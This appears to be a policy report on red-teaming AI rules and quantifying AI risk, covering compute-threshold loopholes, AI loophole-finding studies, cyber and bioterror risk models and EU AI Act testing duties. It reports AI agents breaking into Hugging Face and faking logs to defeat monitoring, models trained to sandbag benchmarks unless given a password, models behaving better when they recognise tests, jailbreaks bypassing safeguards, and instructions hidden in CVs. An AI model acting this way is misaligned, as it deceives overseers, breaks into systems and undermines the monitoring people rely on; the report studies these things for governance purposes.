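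A court might well reject the prosecutor's reading of "comparable severity", since it would make the $500 million figure rather pointless. Chilson would reply that most cases never reach a court ruling. His example is Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained data from about 50 million profiles in violation of Facebook's terms. The example supports his point imperfectly, as he partly concedes, because Facebook was already under an order that followed earlier allegations. The scenarios show what an official could try, but not how often one would try it or how many real harms a tighter text would let through.

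### Repairs that pull in opposite directions

Someone worried about companies would keep the phrase "of comparable severity", because a company could otherwise argue that it caused only $499 million in damage and so fell below the $500 million threshold. Someone worried about prosecutors would delete it. Closing loopholes generally widens a rule, while guarding against overreach narrows it. A narrow rule can miss incidents, as SB 53's definition did when it failed to cover an escape without injuries.

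A team that plays only one adversary will therefore tend to push a text in one direction and call every change an improvement. Chilson's list of possible scenarios included an auditor who follows the letter of the law to keep a client happy, which is close to avoision, but both scenarios he worked through concerned enforcers.

Some repairs avoid the trade-off by separating whom a rule covers from what officials may do to them. For example, a duty to send the regulator a one-page notice can apply very widely without giving officials much power, but a power to stop a product's release should apply to few companies and have a deadline.

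### A compute threshold from start to finish

Suppose a law requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations to test it for dangerous abilities and have an outsider check the results. The EU AI Act uses the same threshold to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties.

The rule is meant to get the most capable models tested before the public can use them. It uses computation as a proxy for capability because a developer can estimate computation before training begins.

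*Actors.* A large developer wants to release its model soon. A university wants to build small models without hiring lawyers. The regulator wants to catch dangerous models, but a future head of the agency might want to stop AI development or approve every model.

*Search.* By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is over the limit, but the duty applies only to models on sale, so the developer keeps the model in-house. It then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of them written by the big model. Training on the big model's text, called distillation, passes on some of its abilities. The small model takes 6.3 × 10²⁴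 operations, which is under the limit, so the developer can sell it untested.

Distillation is one of several routes that Yew and colleagues list. Here are those routes and the simplest one, stopping training early, assessed against the three avoision criteria.

| Route | Within the text? | Defeats the purpose? | Would it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a distilled model and keep the large one in-house | Yes | Yes, if dangerous abilities carry over | Usually, since small models are cheaper to run |
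| Stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations | Yes | Partly, since the model is somewhat weaker | Only if testing costs more than the lost quality |
| Spread training over many owners' machines so that nobody can count | Doubtful, since the true total is still over the limit | Yes | Rarely, for a company with its own data centre |
| Find ways to train equally capable models with less computation | Yes | Yes | Yes, even if there were no rule |

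The last route hardly counts as gaming, because companies would take it anyway to save money. But it may weaken the rule the most, because a fixed number covers fewer of the dangerous models each year.

The drafters' natural response to distillation is to count the computation used to generate the training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the big model's trillion tokens add 8 × 10²³ operations. That raises the small model's total to 7.1 × 10²⁴, which is still under the limit, so this change doesn't close the loophole.

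The drafters could instead add the big model's entire training to the small model's total. The total would then be about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the rule would cover the developer. But a university that adjusts a tiny model using a few thousand answers from a commercial chatbot would also have to count the chatbot's total, and a hostile official could use this to shut down academic work. To protect the university, the drafters could exempt any model whose own training took less than 10²⁴ operations. The developer could then qualify for the exemption by distilling into a model with 10 billion parameters, which takes 9 × 10²³ operations. Whether that matters depends on how dangerous a model of that size can be, which changes as training methods improve.

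Measuring capability directly would avoid this calculation, and the EU AI Act also allows officials to classify models by benchmarks and other technical indicators. Yew and colleagues describe two ways to evade these measures as well. A developer could choose benchmarks on which its model performs poorly, or train the model to underperform in tests. Other researchers have already trained models to do badly on selected benchmarks unless the prompt contains a password.

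So the regulator should probably choose the tests and keep some secret, which gives officials more discretion. They would also need a way to update the number. Chilson complained that SB 1047 let a state board redefine its thresholds without clear limits, so the legislature might let officials change the number once a year, by no more than a factor of ten, if they publish their reasons.

A reasonable final version would split the duty in two. Crossing the threshold would require only a notice to the regulator, and a poor result on the regulator's own tests would trigger the outside check, with a time limit. A small, very efficient model could still escape notice. The legislature would know about this risk when it voted, and could accept it or pay for more monitoring.

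### Playing it out

In a tabletop exercise, different people play the actors, so no player knows everyone's plans the way a lone reader would. A facilitator hands out the draft law and a scenario, and the players take turns to act. The person playing the regulator may use only the powers and information that the text provides. For the compute rule, one person could play the large developer, another the university and a third the agency, with a new agency head taking over halfway through.

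This format exposes problems of timing and information well, because players have to act on what they know at the time. But a single game shows only one possible course of events, which depends on who is playing, and a clever player can make a rule look worse than it is.

Software can repeat the game many times. Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulated markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error and copy successful rivals. About 37 per cent of firms settled just inside the legal limit under a vague rule, compared with 41 per cent under a precise, machine-readable one. The simulation's index of consumer harm was also higher under the precise rule, at 0.202 compared with 0.175.

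Letting the regulator adjust the rule and its audit rate in response to harm or crowding near the limit lowered the index only to 0.194. Adding partly random audits and a backstop triggered by signs of actual harm lowered it to 0.177 without increasing the expected number of audits. The backstop accounted for most of this reduction. In a separate comparison, harm returned to 0.197 without the backstop but rose only to 0.179 without the random element. For a compute threshold, this favours a duty that also applies when a model below the limit shows signs of causing harm.

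The vague rule did slightly better than any of the precise ones. This suggests that clarity isn't always a virtue, but the harm index leaves out the kind of abuse that vague wording makes possible in Chilson's scenarios. All the data are also synthetic. The simulation was designed so that behaviour near the limit was cheap for firms and harmful to consumers, so the results show how a mechanism could work but not how large its effect is in a real industry.

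### What AI tools can find

The simplest computer tools check a text's structure. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,804 American bills on AI and automated decisions, and showed how to draw a bill's definitions as a network, with an arrow from each term to the terms it relies on. A loop in the network means the definitions are circular.

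Their example of the damage comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an older US law. A "consumer report" must come from a "consumer reporting agency", and an agency is partly defined as a business that furnishes consumer reports. Data brokers have used these definitions to argue that they are neither selling reports nor acting as agencies. Pham and colleagues found a milder circular definition in the proposed AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, and could fix it by deleting a reference to personal data from the definition of "process". This kind of check takes little effort and is worth running on any bill, but it finds only faults in the wording, so it would have found nothing wrong with the compute rule.

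Finding conduct that exploits a rule is harder. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, translated selected corporate and tax laws into formal rules and had a program search for ways to set up a multinational company. All the complete plans did the same business in the same countries, so under neutral tax law they should have earned roughly the same after tax. Instead, their profits clustered at sharply different levels, and the most profitable group relied on two Dutch provisions behind a well-known avoidance scheme, the "Dutch sandwich". The researchers had chosen this scheme as their demonstration, so the search found a scheme they already knew.

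Language models can find loopholes in ordinary legal text. Liu and colleagues built 32 simulated regulations from real ones whose loopholes institutions had later closed, leaving out the fixes. They told the model to maximise its score under each regulation, without asking it to look for loopholes. Its strategies matched 61 per cent of the historical fixes. Under the US drug-patent rules, it first found a delaying tactic that Congress had restricted in 2003, then settlements that the Supreme Court opened to challenge in 2013, and then practices that bills still before Congress would restrict.

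These results are impressive, but the extra training explains less of them than the headline suggests. Without it, the same model matched 54 per cent when the researchers sampled many answers. Some of these loopholes may also have been in the model's original training data, since they had appeared in news reports and forums. On loopholes that the researchers had planted in fictional worlds, sampling beat the extra training by 61 per cent to 52. With or without the extra training, a fairly small model found more than half the known loopholes, and the strongest models of late 2026 could probably find more.

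Older results were much worse. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) asked lawyers to plant serious but inconspicuous flaws in real statutes, and the best of six models found 10 per cent of them. Those models date from the first half of 2025, and each test question had only one correct answer, so the score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

Checking the loopholes a model proposes may be a bigger problem than producing them. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, took 36 known US tax schemes and changed one step in each so that it would certainly fail. OpenAI's o3 still judged 12 of the broken schemes viable, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. Yet an earlier OpenAI model had produced what appears to be an entirely new scheme that works. The model that Liu and colleagues trained had the opposite weakness, recognising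 only 37 per cent of its own loopholes as exploitative when asked to review them. Liu and colleagues recommend using such systems to stress-test rules before they take effect, with experts checking every proposed loophole.

### Roadmaps, politics and missing results

Publishing a loophole can help people use it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, publicly describes abusive schemes but leaves out the detail needed to carry them out. Blair-Stanek and colleagues needed at least nine hours of expert time to reconstruct and verify each scheme, which would cost about $9,000 at the $1,000 an hour that many tax specialists charge. That might deter a small business, but it wouldn't deter a large company, whose evasion matters more.

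The stage a rule has reached matters more. Before a vote, drafters can fix a published loophole in an afternoon. After it, Chilson points out, changing the statute could take years, so warning the regulator privately is often better than publishing. Liu and colleagues limited the danger by building their historical tests from loopholes that institutions had already closed.

The charge of political bias is harder to answer. Chilson is open about opposing SB 1047 from the start and finding its supporters' motives misguided. Yew and colleagues are less openly partisan, but their method requires them to decide what the EU AI Act is for. They treat research that a company keeps to itself as contrary to the Act's intent, though they acknowledge that its research exemption doesn't mention openness. A company could argue in good faith that the exemption exists to encourage research of any kind.

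Using a language model to analyse a policy doesn't make the analysis neutral. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several commercial models the same instructions for scoring how strongly policies emphasise different goals. For the AI provisions of a US defence act, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored the emphasis on national security at 71 out of 100, while DeepSeek's model scored it at 39. Carvão and colleagues argue that value-neutral policy analysis is impossible and that analysts should publish their assumptions. In policy red-teaming, it would help to give the same draft to two teams with different goals for the policy and have the drafters respond to both.

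No published study seems to have compared how laws perform with and without red-teaming, so whether it produces better laws is unknown. The nearest thing to evidence is the history of SB 1047, whose sponsors removed criminal penalties, a new regulatory division and several open-ended powers. Chilson says many of these changes answered concerns about overreach that supporters had dismissed as fanciful. So hostile reading can change a bill, although industry was also lobbying for changes in the same direction. The bill was vetoed, so nobody could see how the revised version would have worked.

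A legislature's drafting office could test red-teaming properly and fairly cheaply by sending a random half of its technical bills to a red team before the final vote. Over the next five years, it would count how many bills in each half needed corrective amendments or ended up in court over their definitions.

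## How does a threat model become a risk assessment?

In the compute-threshold example, the legislature had to decide whether to accept the risk from small, efficient models that escape the rule. It needed some idea of how large the risk was to decide sensibly. To get that from a threat model, someone has to put numbers on each scenario and compare the result with a stated tolerance.

The arithmetic is easy, but good inputs are scarce, especially for the dangers that worry people most.

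### Writing the chain

A threat like "criminals could use AI to hack companies" is too vague to estimate. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) recommends that analysts trace each large harm back to particular actors, capabilities and vulnerabilities.

Suppose the actor is a gang of about ten people who break into mid-sized companies, lock their files and demand a ransom. The analyst lists the steps the gang must take, in order, and the safeguard against each one. The figures here are invented.

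| Step | Safeguard | Chance without the AI model | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the company's network | Software updates, staff training | 20% | 40% |
| Reach the important files | Separated networks, monitoring | 25% | 30% |
| Lock the files and cause lasting damage | Offline backups | 20% | 25% |
| Whole attack | | 1% | 3% |

The analyst can multiply these chances because each is the chance that the gang completes a step once it has completed the earlier ones. The AI model triples the gang's chance of success, mostly by helping at the first step. A safeguard that removed the model's help only at the first step would lower the overall chance from 3 per cent to 1.5 per cent, while one that removed it only at the last step would lower it to 2.4 per cent.

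Some steps have alternative routes, like the "OR" branches of an attack tree. With the model's help, the gang might have a 25 per cent chance of tricking an employee and a 20 per cent chance of exploiting a software flaw. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 60 per cent (0.75 × 0.8), so the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 per cent, the figure in the table.

Analysts can also build the chain backwards. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start with the harm and work back to the paths an attacker could take, because a team that starts from a favourite attack technique is less likely to find problems that matter outside the test.

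Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that splitting an attack into narrower steps makes each step easier for experts to judge and shows where the bottlenecks are. But every split leaves out some routes that an expert would have included in a broader estimate, and two experts may picture different attacks while filling in the same chain. Small errors also compound. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the overall chance is 35 per cent, but at 80 per cent per step it falls to 11 per cent.

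### The basic formula

The simplest measure of risk is:

**Expected yearly harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

Suppose gangs of this kind make 2,000 attempts a year and each success costs the victim $2 million. Without the model, 1 per cent of attempts succeed, so the expected harm is $40 million a year. With the model, 3 per cent succeed and the expected harm rises by $80 million to $120 million a year.

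The model's developer now adds a safeguard that stops the model from helping in 90 per cent of attempts. That cuts the added harm to $8 million a year. If the developer has said it will tolerate up to $20 million a year, it can release the model.

Then a red team finds that half the attempts can bypass the safeguard. Those attempts get the model's full help and add $40 million. The other half still face the safeguard and add $4 million, so the total is $44 million, more than twice the tolerance. The same calculation gives the engineers a target, since the added harm falls below $20 million once fewer than one attempt in six can get round the safeguard. (Finding no bypass wouldn't have shown that none exists.)

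A second safeguard that also stops 90 per cent of the help would cut the original $8 million to $0.8 million only if the two fail independently. If one jailbreak defeats both, the second safeguard adds nothing. Ee and colleagues give the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, where a single tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries.

The formula also treats its three terms as independent, though they affect one another. If attacks succeed three times as often, more gangs will probably start attempting them. If that raises the number of attempts from 2,000 to 3,000, the added harm before any safeguard is $140 million rather than $80 million. Harm per success can change too, because attacks spread between connected systems, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out.

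Two risks can have the same expected harm but distribute it very differently. Forty extra ransomware attacks a year at $2 million each cost $80 million, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of an $80 billion disaster has the same expected cost. An insurer could cover the attacks, but the disaster might bankrupt it. So a risk tolerance may need two limits, one on expected harm and one on the chance of exceeding some very large loss.

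Aviation has had a numerical risk tolerance for decades. Murray and colleagues cite the US regulator's rule that failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. These are easier to test, but they don't specify how much harm the company is willing to accept.

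### Measuring uplift

The example assumed that the model triples the gang's success rate. That ratio is one way to express uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as people's performance with the model divided by their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. They recommend also testing the model alone, to see whether the people contribute anything.

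Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team reports rarely compare the model with ordinary tools. Without that comparison, a red team that gets dangerous instructions out of a model can't tell whether it has found a new danger or only information that people could already find with a search engine.

The ratio alone isn't enough for a risk assessment, because the formula needs both success rates. A rise from 1 per cent to 3 per cent is threefold, and so is a rise from one in a million to three in a million. If nobody can do the task unaided, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new capability.

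Two trials of uplift in biology, both published in February 2026, had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, the novices with language models also beat experts who had no AI help.

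In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with little laboratory experience in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

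These results are compatible, because laboratory work depends on manual skill and practice as well as knowledge. Both laboratory groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource. The people with language models still tended to get further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with no uplift or with a doubling, but a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying level, looks unlikely for those models.

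In a risk assessment, the right figure depends on the step. Fourfold might be reasonable for planning, and 1.4-fold for laboratory work. Applying the fourfold figure to every step would exaggerate the risk. Both trials used models from mid-2025, and current models are far stronger, so neither figure is a safe estimate of uplift today.

### Nine models of AI-enabled cyberattack

The most detailed published attempt to apply this method to AI comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to spying by states. They broke the number of attempts per year into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. They then estimated the chance of success step by step, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

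The researchers estimated the baseline from crime statistics and case studies mostly from before attackers widely used AI. No such data existed for uplift, so they used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting informed guesses. They linked each guess to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI models, by asking, in effect, "If this is the hardest hacking task the AI can solve, how likely is the gang to succeed at this step?" Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and guessed again.

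The researchers put the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability at each point depends on the points that lead to it. A computer repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and calculated the resulting harm, producing a spread of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

The process takes a lot of expert time. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, and each had to make about 50 estimates and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers for implausible values.

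In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI available in late 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional increase was for amateur phishing. Strangely, the estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' reasoning was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's. When a baseline includes a small chance of enormous losses, a narrower range that leaves them out lowers the average even if nothing else changes. The fall may therefore come partly from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty.

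On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times larger. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore be far too low. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and suggest using the models to compare risks and see whether they are rising or falling.

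Their figures correspond to the $80 million in the worked example rather than the $8 million. They assumed that attackers could use the AI's full abilities, because jailbreaks were common, and left out any new defences that victims might adopt. They note that an analyst could multiply the figures by the chance that an attacker gets past the AI's safeguards. Red-teaming could estimate that chance.

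### Estimates for engineered epidemics

Cybercrime at least provides plenty of cases to count. For engineered epidemics, analysts have almost none. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers a lone attacker or a very small group who build a virus to start an epidemic. The model has six parameters:

- how many people of each type there are, such as specialist biologists or science graduates;
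- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory;
- what share the authorities would catch or stop;
- how many would try in a given year;
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic;
- how many people would die.

In Righetti's AI scenario, future systems enable an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and help attackers plan. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent, partly because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely than specialist biologists to attempt an attack. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

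Three surveys have produced estimates of a similar size. In one, six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial and the risk of a major outbreak.

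| Source of estimate | Event | Yearly chance at baseline | Yearly chance if AI gives substantial help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, median expert | Human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | Human-caused outbreak, accidents included, with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |

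The AI described in the last column differs between surveys. In the larger survey, one condition was that language models match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the condition was a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial.

The agreement between the three surveys is less reassuring than it looks. They aren't fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute ran two of them and helped with the third. Respondents also disagreed far more than the medians suggest. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the baseline risk at 0.005 per cent or less, while another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high.

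Nobody can check most of these numbers, but the trial tested the experts' judgement. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with language models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40 per cent, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16 per cent, though these differences are uncertain because the groups were small. Still, the result is awkward for a method that depends on subject experts, because nearly all the groups' errors were overestimates of the novices' success or of how much AI would help them.

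After respondents learned the result, their median estimate of outbreak risk fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The small change may have been reasonable, because laboratory skill is only one of many things needed to cause an outbreak, and respondents had no reason to change their estimates of the risk from accidents much.

### When the AI itself causes the harm

The threat models so far in this section involve a person using AI as a tool, but threat models also have to cover misalignment, where an AI system pursues something its developer didn't intend, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control as well as misuse, but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks by people. One difficulty they point out is that loss of control has no baseline without AI to compare against.

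The lack of a baseline makes the calculation easier in one way, because all the harm is added harm and nothing has to be subtracted. But the baseline also supplied most of the analyst's data. Ransomware gangs have a history, known motives and typical ransom demands. A model that has just finished training has no record of behaviour in the outside world, and its successor may behave differently. To turn the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed into a rate, an analyst would need to know how many tests the companies had run in which a model could have broken in.

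It is also hard to say what counts as a separate attempt. Two thousand gangs mostly succeed or fail separately, so a 3 per cent success rate produces about 60 successes nearly every year. Two thousand copies of one model share the same training and may share the same fault. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year of a fault that makes every copy do harm, the expected number of harmful acts is still 60 a year, but most years have none and about one year in 33 has 2,000. The many agents at Hugging Face likewise took part in a single event.

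The safeguards also work differently. Refusal training and misuse filters make it harder for a criminal to get the model's help, but they do little when nobody has asked the model for anything harmful. The remaining safeguards are isolation, limited access and monitoring, and a capable model may learn how these work and act to defeat them, as the agents at Hugging Face did by faking logs. If an analyst had estimated from tests with genuine logs that the monitoring had a 90 per cent chance of catching an intrusion, the estimate would have been wrong.

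Testing is the obvious substitute for the missing history. A company can run the same model thousands of times and record everything it does, which no one can do with a criminal gang. But a model may recognise a test and behave better in it or, as Vaccaro and colleagues warn, deliberately perform below its ability.

For now, working backwards from particular harms seems more sensible than putting a single probability on misalignment. An analyst can ask what access a model would need to falsify logs or copy itself to another company's computers, and which safeguards would still work if it tried. Engineers can test the conditional answers this produces, such as "if the model tries, it succeeds a third of the time". The analyst still has to guess the chance that it tries, and states that guess openly.

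### The dispute over numbers

A good argument for quantifying risk is that numerical predictions are easier to check than verbal ones. Almost any outcome is consistent with a warning of a "significant" increase in cybercrime. Murray and colleagues argue that analysts who predict a tenfold rise in damage have to re-examine their assumptions if the yearly figures hardly change. Numbers also help two people who disagree about a risk find out where they disagree. One may think that AI gives little help with planning, and the other that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, and these disagreements call for different evidence.

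There are precedents in other industries, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025). *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also argues that people need a numerical threshold to know when they are approaching it.

The nuclear comparison is limited because attackers, unlike valves, can study a safety report and change their plans. Researchers have argued for years about whether such methods suit terrorism, a debate Righetti summarises. Two scholars of nuclear terrorism used similar models and reached very different conclusions. Many researchers recommend a "semi-quantitative" approach, which presents numbers alongside a discussion of motives and evidence. In biology, experts cited by the Federation of American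 Scientists (2026) say that even a credible baseline is hard to set because data are uncertain, environments differ and hands-on skill matters.

Critics worry most about comparing risk estimates with thresholds. Righetti estimates that the AI scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion, and concludes that this meets the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. The reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 extra deaths, or roughly $50 billion at the same value per life, which would fall short, so a company could reach either decision using a credible estimate. Righetti's own 90 per cent range for total expected deaths in that scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000.

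A developer could also choose its assumptions to suit the decision. In the worked example, a developer that wanted to release its model could estimate that 10 per cent of attempts bypass the safeguard. The added harm would then come to about $15 million, well within the tolerance, and the report would look as rigorous as one based on honest estimates.

The critics are right that these estimates can't yet serve as a pass mark, at least for rare catastrophes. But a company that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to release its model, and its executives will judge the odds privately, in a way nobody else can examine. A rough published estimate is better, as long as the company shows the range and says which assumption, if wrong, would reverse the decision. In the example, that assumption is the share of attempts that get past the safeguard, which outsiders could test.

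The precision of an estimate should also depend on the evidence. Dollar figures make sense for phishing because there are many cases every year. For an epidemic that has never happened, a range such as "between one in a thousand and one in a hundred a year" is probably the most precise estimate anyone can defend.

### Scenarios missing from the list

All these calculations cover only the scenarios that someone wrote down. Murray and colleagues began with 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, and cut them to a manageable number by favouring attacks that were realistic and had happened before. They acknowledge that this favours familiar dangers, but argue that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

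The Hugging Face break-in came about seven months after the nine scenarios were published. All nine had human attackers, so none described AI agents that attacked a company on their own. The defence of the scenarios may still hold in dollar terms, since the break-in probably cost far less than a year of ordinary ransomware. But a regulator that relied on the scenarios would have had no estimate for the event that most changed the political debate in California.

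The standard way for engineers to handle this problem is to add a leak term, an extra probability for routes the analyst hasn't listed. If the listed routes give a 3 per cent chance of success and the leak term is 1 per cent, the total is just under 4 per cent. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they hadn't covered every route. Zero is almost certainly too low, but any other value would be hard to justify.

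A more complete list of scenarios would help more than a better guess at the leak term. Ee and colleagues recommend that several teams identify risks independently and that someone then attack the analysis. If two teams produce mostly the same scenarios, the list may be nearly complete, although teams with the same training will tend to miss the same things. If their lists barely overlap, there are probably many more scenarios that neither team has found.

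A company could also estimate its leak term from experience. At the end of each year, it would count how many of its incidents and near misses matched no scenario on the list it had at the start. If three out of thirty matched none, about a tenth came from outside its threat model, and next year's assessment should allow for that.

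## What do laws and standards require as of December 2026?

Much of the work of writing out attack chains, estimating losses and counting surprises each year is voluntary for developers. Of the main AI rules, only the European Union's rules for the most capable models expressly require adversarial testing. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, but let them decide most of its content. US federal guidance recommends red-teaming but doesn't require it.

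### The most capable models in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which mostly means models above the 10²⁵-operation threshold. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out four duties. A provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing";
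- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay";
- keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure.

The explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* adds that providers should evaluate a model before first putting it on the market. The testing can be internal or independent, so under the Act alone a provider's own staff could do all of it.

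Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025). The Code is voluntary. Providers that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, and those that don't must satisfy the European Commission by other adequate means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

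The chapter follows roughly the same path from threat model to risk assessment as the ransomware example. A signatory identifies systemic risks, writes scenarios for each one, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The scenarios are supposed to shape the tests. If one describes a gang using the model to break into a company, for instance, the testers should find out which steps of the break-in the model makes easier. Red-teaming is one of several methods the Code lists, along with benchmarks and studies of human uplift.

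A signatory must also send the AI Office a report on the model before release and take corrective action if the risk is unacceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Unlike the Act, the Code normally requires outside evaluators as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions, which apply if the developer has shown that the model is comparably safe to another one or couldn't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get generous access, including to the model's internal activity and to versions with the fewest safety measures. A tester who sees only the finished product may learn that a filter works but not what the model could do if the filter failed.

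The chapter covers models, not the systems built on them, though signatories are supposed to consider the software likely to surround a model. A flaw like the outdated video tool that Microsoft's red team found would therefore mostly fall outside it.

### High-risk systems

The Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. The provider must also test the system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined in advance. Article 15 requires the system to withstand outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses, for example by poisoning its training data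 or designing inputs to cause mistakes.

Together, these articles come close to requiring a threat model. But Article 15 requires systems to be resilient without expressly requiring anyone to test them by attacking them. The provider of a hiring tool could check that it ranks ordinary CVs consistently, review its defences on paper and declare it resilient. If applicants later reached the top of the list by hiding instructions in their CVs, a regulator could argue that the provider had broken Article 15, but only after employers had been using the tool for months.

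None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the robustness duty for years, provided it didn't significantly change the design.

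The same regulation contains a stricter rule that took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Officials assessing the safeguards are to consider foreseeable ways of getting round them. This gives providers a strong reason to red-team, because they can hardly know how well their safeguards hold up without attacking them. The regulation also states that the ban on child abuse material shouldn't prevent legitimate red-teaming to check compliance, where national law allows it.

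### California, New York and Illinois

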